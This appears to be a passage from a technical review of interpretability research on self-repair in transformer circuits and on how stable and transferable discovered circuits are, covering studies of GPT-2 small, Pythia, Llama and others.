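They also removed induction heads from eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. Also removing the ten remaining heads that conditional co-ablation scored highest always did more damage than removing ten random heads. But in three of the eight models, removing the next ten strongest induction heads instead did even more damage. The best gradient-based method also did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average across model families. These experiments support the claim that other heads compensate for missing induction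 heads, but they give little reason to prefer conditional co-ablation for finding those heads.

### Removing the name movers by degrees

Removing heads completely can't show whether backups switch on at a threshold or respond gradually. Gong and colleagues therefore multiplied the outputs of all three name movers by 1 − α, so that α = 0 leaves the heads unchanged and α = 1 removes them. The third column of the table gives the size of the backups' outputs relative to their size in the intact model. The last two columns give the further loss of margin from ablating a backup or a random head at that α.

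| Share removed (α) | Margin | Size of backups' outputs | Loss from ablating a backup | Loss from ablating a random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 0.50 | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 1 | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups' importance rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, and the intermediate values are less than 0.001 from a straight line between the first and last. The size of their outputs grows almost as steadily, but by only 15%, while their direct contribution triples in the main experiment. Most of the change must therefore be in what the heads write rather than how much.

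The margin falls by 0.081 over the first quarter of the removal, but by only 0.041 over the last quarter. It ends at 2.357, compared with 2.290 in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Opposition that was there all along

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that most self-repair comes from later components that already counteract an earlier component's signal in the intact model, rather than from a reaction to damage. On their account, when the signal weakens, these components counteract it proportionally less, which looks like compensation to a researcher who compares only the intact and ablated models.

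Their main evidence comes from experiments on true and false statements with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for just over half of the verdict. They varied the core's signal along their dose scale, from λ = 1 (the normal activation) to λ = −1 (a full swap with a matched statement that has the opposite answer) and beyond. At each dose they measured how much a later unit contributes to the correct verdict by replacing that unit's activation with its value on the matched statement and recording how much of the margin disappeared.

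They fitted each unit's contribution with a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Here b is the unit's contribution at λ = 0, when the core favours neither answer, and γ is the strength of the unit's coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. They call a unit with a positive γ a relay, which contributes less as the signal weakens and so passes the damage on.

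One Mistral neuron has b = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. Its fitted contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint and about 0.01 after a full swap. The increase of 0.80 from the intact model to the swapped one comes almost entirely from the loss of the neuron's negative contribution, though comparing only those two models might suggest that the neuron had started to support the answer.

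Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. The 68 include units that respond to the core regardless of how well a straight line fits their response.

The evidence that the response is linear comes from two doses, 0.5 and −0.5, measured after the line was fitted to the other three. The fitted lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these two doses, depending on the model. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the true response bends slightly. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the line no longer applies. The linear law is best treated as a good approximation between two natural activations.

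### The same law on the indirect-object heads

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the law on GPT-2 small. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped their activations between prompts in which the two names trade places. Ten heads already linked to the task can respond because they come after layer 9. The table lists their slopes, in logits per unit of dose.

| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the law? |
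|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | Extra candidate backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved response |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | no, slope too small |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | no, slope too small |

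Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Head 10.7 has the largest slope, about seven times the next largest. This fits the earlier findings of McDougall and colleagues, since a copy-suppression head should weaken in step with the prediction it suppresses. Head 11.10, the exception with the curved response, seems to receive the name movers' signal largely through 10.7. Its response became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the core.

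They also compared the direction in which the name movers write with the weights that each later head uses to read the stream. Heads whose query weights aligned more closely with that direction had steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten heads), but alignment with the key and value weights showed no such relationship. This suggests that the name movers affect later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend.

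Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as a clear example of a dormant backup, whose contribution triples when the name movers are zeroed, yet the swap hardly affects it. The type of intervention might explain the conflict. Zeroing the name movers deletes everything they write, including whatever is common to both prompts, whereas the swap changes only what differs between them. The choice of measure might also explain it, since the zeroing experiment measures the head's direct contribution and the swap experiment measures the total effect of replacing its activation. The choice of removed heads doesn't explain it, because 10.0, the only name mover missing from the swap, is in the same layer as 10.6 and can't influence it. Running both interventions with a single measure would show whether the intervention or the measure is responsible.

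The fits are also somewhat sensitive to how the analysis is set up. Leaving out the undamaged run makes two of the later heads fail the test and makes one head that the swap can't affect pass it. With a different choice of reference activations, all ten later heads pass. Ten heads in one small model can show that the law is plausible for this circuit, but not how widely it applies.

### What the straight line can decide

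We can check both readings against the partial-removal table, whose data Gong and colleagues collected for the recruitment view. Scaling down a head's output moves it in a straight line towards zero. If the backups respond linearly to the name movers' signal, their importance should also rise in a straight line, and it does. If they switched on at a particular level of damage, their importance would stay flat and then jump.

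A straight line doesn't rule out recruitment, however. To prove that measurements of the intact model can miss a backup, Gong and colleagues use a toy model whose answer is

answer = q + (1 − q) × backup

where q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, and the backup's activation is 1. With q = 1 the backup contributes nothing, so it is completely dormant. But if q falls gradually, its contribution is 1 − q, which is a straight line. Setting q = (1 + λ)/2 turns this into 0.5 − 0.5λ, which is exactly Ahmad and colleagues' law with a slope of −0.5. The same head is a dormant backup on one description and a counterweight on the other.

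The two readings differ more clearly about what a unit does before the damage. In the intact model, the Mistral neuron and head 10.7 both oppose the right answer. The backups in GPT-2 small slightly favor it on average. They add 0.57 to the intact margin, and ablating one lowers it by 0.047. The name movers therefore seem to hold back heads that are already helping slightly. "Standing opposition" describes copy suppression and erasure well, but for the backups it can mean only that they respond negatively to the name movers' signal.

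The straight line could also result from averaging over prompts. If every backup switched on abruptly, but at a different level of damage on each prompt, the average would still rise in a straight line as long as those levels were evenly spread. Measuring the response on single prompts, at closely spaced values of α, would distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out components that respond only after an ablation.

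### Three estimates for normalisation

The papers appear to disagree about how much self-repair comes from normalisation, but each figure is a share of something different.

| Source | Estimate | Perturbation | What the share refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | possibly 30% | Replacing single heads' outputs | Repair of direct effects on the logit of the correct token, in ordinary text |
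| Gong and colleagues | about 19% | Setting three name movers to zero | Growth in the backups' scores on the indirect-object task |
| Ahmad and colleagues | at most 4.5% | Swapping the core neurons' activations | Change in the contributions of three later neurons to a true/false verdict |

When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model during the ablations, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth in score. The score squares each effect, so the missing 19% isn't a share of logits and can't be compared directly with Rushing and Nanda's 30%.

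Ahmad and colleagues used the change in the stream's size to calculate an upper limit on the share of each neuron's change that normalisation could explain. The largest share was for a Qwen neuron that contributed −2.86 in the intact model. At the highest dose, normalisation multiplied all contributions by 0.89, which alone would change this one by 0.31, to −2.55. The measured change was 6.94, more than twenty times as large. The contribution also went from negative to positive, which multiplying by a positive number can't do.

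Ahmad and colleagues' low figure is compatible with the higher ones because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping its activation replaces it with one of similar size, and large doses can even make the stream longer. They say explicitly that their limit doesn't apply to deletion. The choice of measure also matters, since a 2% rescaling adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only about 0.05 to a margin of 2.57. Normalisation should therefore account for less of the repair in studies that measure the logit margin between two names.

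### A changed circuit or a description that was too narrow

Ablation doesn't change the model's weights, so every remaining head computes the same function of its inputs as before. In that sense, no head can acquire a new role. But circuit descriptions usually assign roles by what heads contribute on normal prompts, and those contributions shift after ablation. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads then supply most of the margin.

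If the recruitment interpretation is right, the original circuit can accurately describe the intact model and still fail to describe the damaged one. Gong and colleagues conclude that an explanation must include how other heads take over when particular heads fail. That could require a separate investigation for every set of heads someone might remove, because measurements of the intact model might not reveal the backups.

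If the standing-response reading is right, the original description of the circuit was too narrow. Its diagram shows the late heads side by side, each writing to the output, but leaves out the influence of the earlier name movers on the later heads. Adding those connections, with a sign and a strength for each, should let one description cover both the intact and the damaged model. Adding more heads would not be enough without also describing how they respond.

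The evidence for this circuit favours the second diagnosis, although "opposition" is the wrong word for the backups. They attend to the right name before the damage, and their response grows smoothly with it, so the response can be predicted from a mild perturbation. In the partial-removal table, weakening the name movers by a quarter raises the loss caused by ablating a backup from 0.047 to 0.062. Linear extrapolation to complete removal predicts 0.107, close to the measured 0.104. The same extrapolation is less accurate for the margin, predicting 2.26 when the measured value is 2.36. Even a good account of the eight backups therefore doesn't fully predict how much of the behaviour survives.

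## Repeating the search to see whether the same circuit comes back

Experiments on self-repair start from a list of circuit heads, such as the 26 in GPT-2 small. The list usually comes from one search, with one sample of prompts and one set of choices about method. If a second search returns a different list, later results about the circuit may depend on which list the researcher used. Repeating the search doesn't damage the model, so it tests only whether the search finds the same heads again.

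### Discovery as estimation from a sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as an estimation problem, like predicting an election from a poll. Each edge has an average effect over all the prompts that express a task. Nobody can run all of those prompts, so researchers average the effect over a sample and select edges by those averages.

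An edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. Some of this variation is real, since an edge can matter more in one sentence than in another. With the gradient-based estimates of EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's scores had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

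Averaging over prompts reduces the noise. With 100 prompts, the average score is accurate to about 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and to about 10% if the two are equal. But building a circuit requires a yes-or-no decision on every edge. If an edge has a true average of 0.102 and the cut-off is 0.100, a sample of 100 prompts would put it below the cut-off about 35% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second. An edge near the cut-off can therefore be included with one sample and excluded with another, even when its average is estimated quite well.

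The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index,

J = (number of edges in both circuits) / (number of edges in either circuit)

If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they have 25 distinct edges in total, so J is 15/25 = 0.6. The index is lower than the share of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other, which is 75% here. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means they share 89% of their edges. Two random 20-edge circuits from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would usually share none, so even a modest index is far above chance.

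### New samples and new wording

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to test how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with replacement, and ran the whole EAP-IG search on each. Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling them, the average overlap was 0.80.

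The two averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. The table shows the five combinations of task and model that have both figures. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
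| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The bootstrap average on these five is only 0.43. Méloux and colleagues take the difference to mean that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more stable when the wording changes.

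That reading is doubtful. A bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a fresh sample from the same source, so the two should produce similar variation if they are the same size. But when Méloux and colleagues generated fresh datasets, the average overlap was 0.79. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama also gave a different answer from the model on about two-thirds of prompts, while the paraphrase circuits did so on less than a fifth. The two sets of runs therefore probably differed in something besides the resampling. The bootstrap figures still show that a search can be unstable, but the comparison is weak evidence that circuits change less with new wording than with new samples.

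### New settings

A researcher also has to choose how to estimate the scores, how to combine them across prompts and what to replace a signal with when corrupting it. Méloux and colleagues varied these choices while keeping the data fixed. In Llama Instruct on the greater-than task, the circuit found by EAP-IG shrank from 28 edges to 10 when they took the median effect of each edge instead of the sum and inserted signals from corrupted prompts instead of averages. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about a fifth of prompts.

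On the indirect-object task, two variants of the method found circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. But both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so the small overlap doesn't show whether good explanations of the behaviour would agree.

The index also drops when circuits differ in size. In the base version of Llama, one setting gave a circuit with 7 edges and another gave one with 448, and their Jaccard index was 0.016. This equals 7/448, so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one, even though the index is close to zero. Papers that report a Jaccard index should therefore also give the circuit sizes.

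In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once and collected 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. The circuits differed in their details, but together they used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, or 1.4%. The edge from head 9.9 to the output appeared in 84% of the circuits, and the edge from the layer 10 MLP to the output in 92%. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index treats all edges as equally important, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by edges that vary.

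### Noise that defines the comparison

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues created the corrupted input by adding Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of the clean prompt, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The search then inserted signals from the run on this noisy input along each edge. The noise defined the comparison prompt and did not disturb the heads themselves, so the experiment did not test damaged heads.

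The amplitude of the noise determines whether the search looks for edges that carry a small change in the input or a large one. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. This may be because noise of this strength changes the model's answer in only some runs, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The result is a good reason to try several strengths of contrast before settling on a circuit.

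### Different circuits that do the same job

Differences between circuits matter most if they reflect differences in what the model computes. Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether they do. The model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, meaning they occur about equally often in the model's training text. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so differences between their circuits shouldn't come from a change in the task.

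ACDC searched for circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. Running each search three times, with fresh words each time, produced 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest that each model has components specialized for rare words.

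Makou and colleagues started from a strict core, which contains only the edges selected in all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain in own condition | Gain in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
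| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The extra edges helped almost equally everywhere, including with common words, so they don't handle only rare ones. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points. Without the core, however, the condition-specific edges had an accuracy of zero.

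The strict core is not enough by itself either, as it kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But a looser core, made of edges selected in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in all four models above 70 million parameters. Makou and colleagues exclude the 70-million-parameter model from this estimate because it is poor at the task.

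Repeated searches within one band gave similar results. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit's performance on the other searches' test prompts was within about 2% of its performance on its own. Makou and colleagues conclude that each search finds one of a set of circuits that work equally well. The result extends earlier findings of non-unique circuits from toy networks to language models, although the team did not enumerate every possible circuit.

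The circuits aren't fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

Each condition's own edges also have a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared when Makou and colleagues used zero ablation, so they suspect that it comes from resampling. In the larger models, though, zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance, which would hide a small advantage even if it were real.

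A second kind of evidence came from interchange interventions, in which Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. Models with more than 70 million parameters gave the inserted prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and crossing bands made almost no difference. But these figures come from late layers, such as the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the stream probably already contains the answer. They show that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but are weaker evidence that the models reach it by the same route.

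The main result also held for subject-verb agreement, where Makou and colleagues extracted another 75 circuits. The edges selected in at least three conditions recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' average accuracy, depending on the model. Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the transfer asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

### Checking that the test can find a real difference

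A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect differences. Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case in which two conditions were known to use different parts of the model. They trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier copy of a token and give the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the text and answer from a memorised table.

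Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, Makou and colleagues removed all the attention heads in the last three layers, then separately removed the MLPs in those layers. They used only the six models in which removing the heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and removing the MLPs damaged recall but not copying.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and each worked almost perfectly on the prompts used to find the others. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with the 0.14 that their sizes alone would produce. A circuit for one rule was about 58% accurate on the other rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other and on average slightly reduced it.

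The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLPs. It would be harder to separate two mechanisms that shared most of their heads but sent different information through them. Makou and colleagues say that their results don't cover specialisation at particular token positions or within a single component.

They also found that ACDC and EAP-IG give very different circuits on the copying task, with an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's were only 2% to 15% accurate, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC's. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured may therefore come from using EAP-IG at circuit sizes too small for it to produce accurate circuits.

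### Whole components or single connections

Whether two circuits seem to differ in function also depends on the test. Connection-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while component-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of the components where the selected edges start. If the search selected only the edge from head A to head B, component-level evaluation also lets A's output reach every later head, every later MLP and the final logits.

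The extra edges can make an inadequate circuit look complete. The strict core of Pythia-1.4B was about 12% accurate with only its own edges, but about 97% accurate when Makou and colleagues kept its components whole. That gap was the largest among the five models. The smallest was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. With component-level scores alone, a researcher would have concluded that the edges common to all conditions were enough for the task, and would have missed that several different sets of additional edges could complete the circuit.

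Component-level evaluation suits the claim that a particular set of heads is enough for a task, if the claim is not about how those heads are connected. Heads can also be more stable than edges. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the word the model had to copy were part of the strict core, even though the circuits' edges overlapped so little. A study of attention heads should therefore report how often each head and each edge comes back.

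### Steadier scores, but a circuit for each template

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduce the sampling problem by changing how the search scores edges. EAP-IG uses the average gradient over its steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), instead matches each gradient with the change in the edge's signal during the same step:

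EAP-IG score = (total change in signal) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (change in signal during step k)

Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first step, where the gradient is 3, and from 1 to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient, which gives (1 × 3) + (3 × 1) = 6. This is the correct total if the gradient is constant within each step. EAP-IG overestimates the effect because most of the change happened in the second step, when the measure was less sensitive to it.

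Wu and colleagues prove that when the outputs of several branches are added together, CEAP ranks the branches by how much corrupting each one would change the total, while EAP-IG can rank them in the wrong order. A transformer's residual stream is such a sum, but later components transform it nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for a whole model.

To test CEAP, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, keeping each sentence template separate. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues used for EAP-IG, so it is unclear how much CEAP would help at five steps.

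CEAP did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with various templates, found a circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

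Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in an unlimited number of ways. The overlap figures don't support so strong a conclusion, since Makou and colleagues found circuits with low overlap that did the same job. Wu and colleagues do describe one functional failure. They patched a circuit found on one prompt into the run on another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Testing each template's circuit on all the other templates would show how common such failures are.

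The near-zero overlap also seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before building each circuit, and an average over several templates can give a stable circuit even if the model uses no such circuit on any single prompt. They also did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups.

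In OpenAI's sparse models, which were trained to have mostly zero weights, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more. The models may have been reusing the same few components for everything, so the greater overlap is not good evidence that they had learned one general method for each task.

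Wu and colleagues are less worried about extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts. On one prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed the model's behaviour by 27%, but some larger circuits missed it by about 8,000%. The extreme scores mostly came from prompts on which the full model barely preferred one answer. The score divides the gap between circuit and model by that preference, and the undivided gap tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others. A huge percentage on one prompt is therefore a reason to check the undivided gap before rejecting the circuit.

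### Certificates for the prompt set

Rerunning a search on samples can show that a circuit is stable on those samples, but other samples might give a different result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that covers every small change to the prompt set, using a method that works with any search algorithm.

1. Delete each prompt from the set at random with probability q.
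2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record the share of runs, p, that include each edge.
4. Include the edge if p is above a threshold τ, exclude it if p is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to r additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log q, rounded down

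Changing r prompts can affect a run only if at least one of them is not deleted, which has a probability of at most 1 − qʳ. With q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, changing one prompt can alter at most 40% of the votes, so an edge with 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, still a majority. Changing two prompts could alter 64% of the votes, so the majority is guaranteed only for r = 1. Deleting 99% of the prompts instead raises the largest guaranteed r to 59, but each search then uses only 1% of the data, so the method needs a large set of prompts.

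Anani and colleagues state that the decision on a certified edge stays the same after any r changes. The arithmetic above, however, guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same. One change could cut an edge's share of the votes from 100% to 60%, and a new run with τ = 0.95 would then abstain on that edge. The method also estimates p from a finite number of runs, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, which Anani and colleagues set at 99.9%.

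Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to search for circuits. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on greater-than. The certified indirect-object circuit still contained about 4,200 edges, or 12.9% of the model's total, which is far too many to read as an explanation. They expect the method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on them.

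The guarantee covers changes to the prompts used to find the circuit, but not changes to the search settings or damage to the circuit's heads. The certificates of Hadad and colleagues instead concern how a fixed circuit behaves when its inputs or the activations around it change. A certified circuit can still be wrong, because a search that returned the same wrong circuit every time would receive a certificate.

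### Interpreting the overlap and reporting it

Low overlap shows that a single search doesn't settle which edges belong in a circuit. It doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms, because the circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B overlapped by less than 0.4 and still did nearly the same job. It also doesn't show that the circuit would fail if damaged. If a model has several routes to an answer, each search might find a different circuit, and the model might still work well after losing one route. Testing that would require intervening on the circuit's own parts.

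Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their own eight combinations of model and task, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, and there the default search returned a circuit with a single edge. All five Pythia models fall short of 0.8 on the copying task, even when the circuits come from the same frequency band. The threshold is therefore a reasonable test for claims about particular edges, but a poor test of whether a circuit works.

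Together, these studies support the following procedure for anyone reporting a circuit.

1. Choose the templates, contrasting prompts, measure, type of ablation and selection rule before searching. Search each template separately before combining them.
2. Repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples. Report the average Jaccard index, the sizes of the circuits, and how often each edge and each head appears.
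3. Change one setting at a time, including the strength of the contrast between prompts, and say which parts of the circuit depend on a particular setting.
4. Evaluate each circuit with only its selected edges intact. Report how its error varies across samples, and don't draw conclusions about mechanisms from circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour.
5. Test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. If the circuits work on one another's prompts, keep the edges that appear in most searches and test that core by itself.
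6. Before concluding that different circuits do the same job, run the same tests on a model with two known mechanisms to check that they can tell the two apart.

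## Carrying the circuit to new prompts and changed weights

A circuit found in every search on one kind of prompt may still fail to explain what the model does on another kind, or after more training. To test the circuit on new prompts, a researcher can run it on them and then search again to see which heads the model uses there. If the weights have changed, the researcher needs to run a new search in the changed model. In both cases, the full model must still be able to do the task, because a circuit can't explain an ability that the model has lost.

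### Prompts that the algorithm can't solve

The rule that Wang and colleagues attributed to the indirect-object circuit discards repeated names, so it gives no answer if both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote such prompts by adding "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. They also wrote a version that mentions Mary three times, where discarding the most repeated name would leave "John", the wrong answer.

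They ran GPT-2 small and the isolated 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, then looked for a new circuit for each variant. The table gives the mean logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model's preference for "Mary" weakens, but a logit difference of 2.12 still makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". The original circuit's preference barely weakens. On the prompts with three Marys, its logit difference is more than two and a half times the full model's, although the algorithm it supposedly implements should fail there.

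The faithfulness test causes this result. It replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, and the original circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". The test therefore cuts off the information that "Mary" is repeated too. This steers the S-inhibition heads towards "John" as the name to avoid, and the name movers copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, John. In the full model, for example, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it favours "John" by more than two to one.

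On the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so cutting off the other names does no harm, and an ordinary faithfulness test would not have revealed the problem.

To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the later mentions of "Mary", which brought the circuit's output much closer to the model's. They also repeated the path-patching search and found the same heads in every class, with no new name movers. The new circuits keep the original 26 heads and 110 connections, and add 10 connections for each extra "Mary". They recover 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on the original prompts.

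It is less clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually gets the answer right. The order of the names also matters. The full model's logit difference is 2.83 when Mary comes first and 1.20 when John does. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2 is a decision point, because it attends about twice as much to whichever name comes first. But a stronger signal after "Mary" should help the later heads find and suppress that name, which would make the model worse when Mary comes first. The model does better in that case, so something else must outweigh this effect.

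The behaviour therefore persisted in a weaker form, and path patching indicates that the heads kept their roles. However, the rule no longer held, and the researchers had to add missing connections to the original circuit diagram.

### Transfer between variants of one task

Wu and colleagues had found different circuits for different sentence templates, and Makou and colleagues had found that circuits for rare words worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer more systematically. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. One task was entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box (for example, a key in box D and a rose in box C) and then names the object in one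 of them. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. They then ran it on another variant and compared it with the circuit found there:

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i, and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. Both terms use the same test prompts, so a variant's difficulty doesn't count against the transferred circuit.

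A small shortfall can still be due to which 200 prompts happen to be in the test set. To estimate this noise, Rai and colleagues drew two bootstrap samples from a variant's test prompts and measured the same circuit's faithfulness on both. They did this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the gap that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but individual floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9, so a 10-point shortfall was much stronger evidence on some variants than on others. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. One pair had a floor of about 122 points because the full model scored almost the same as the empty circuit, and they excluded it.

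| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
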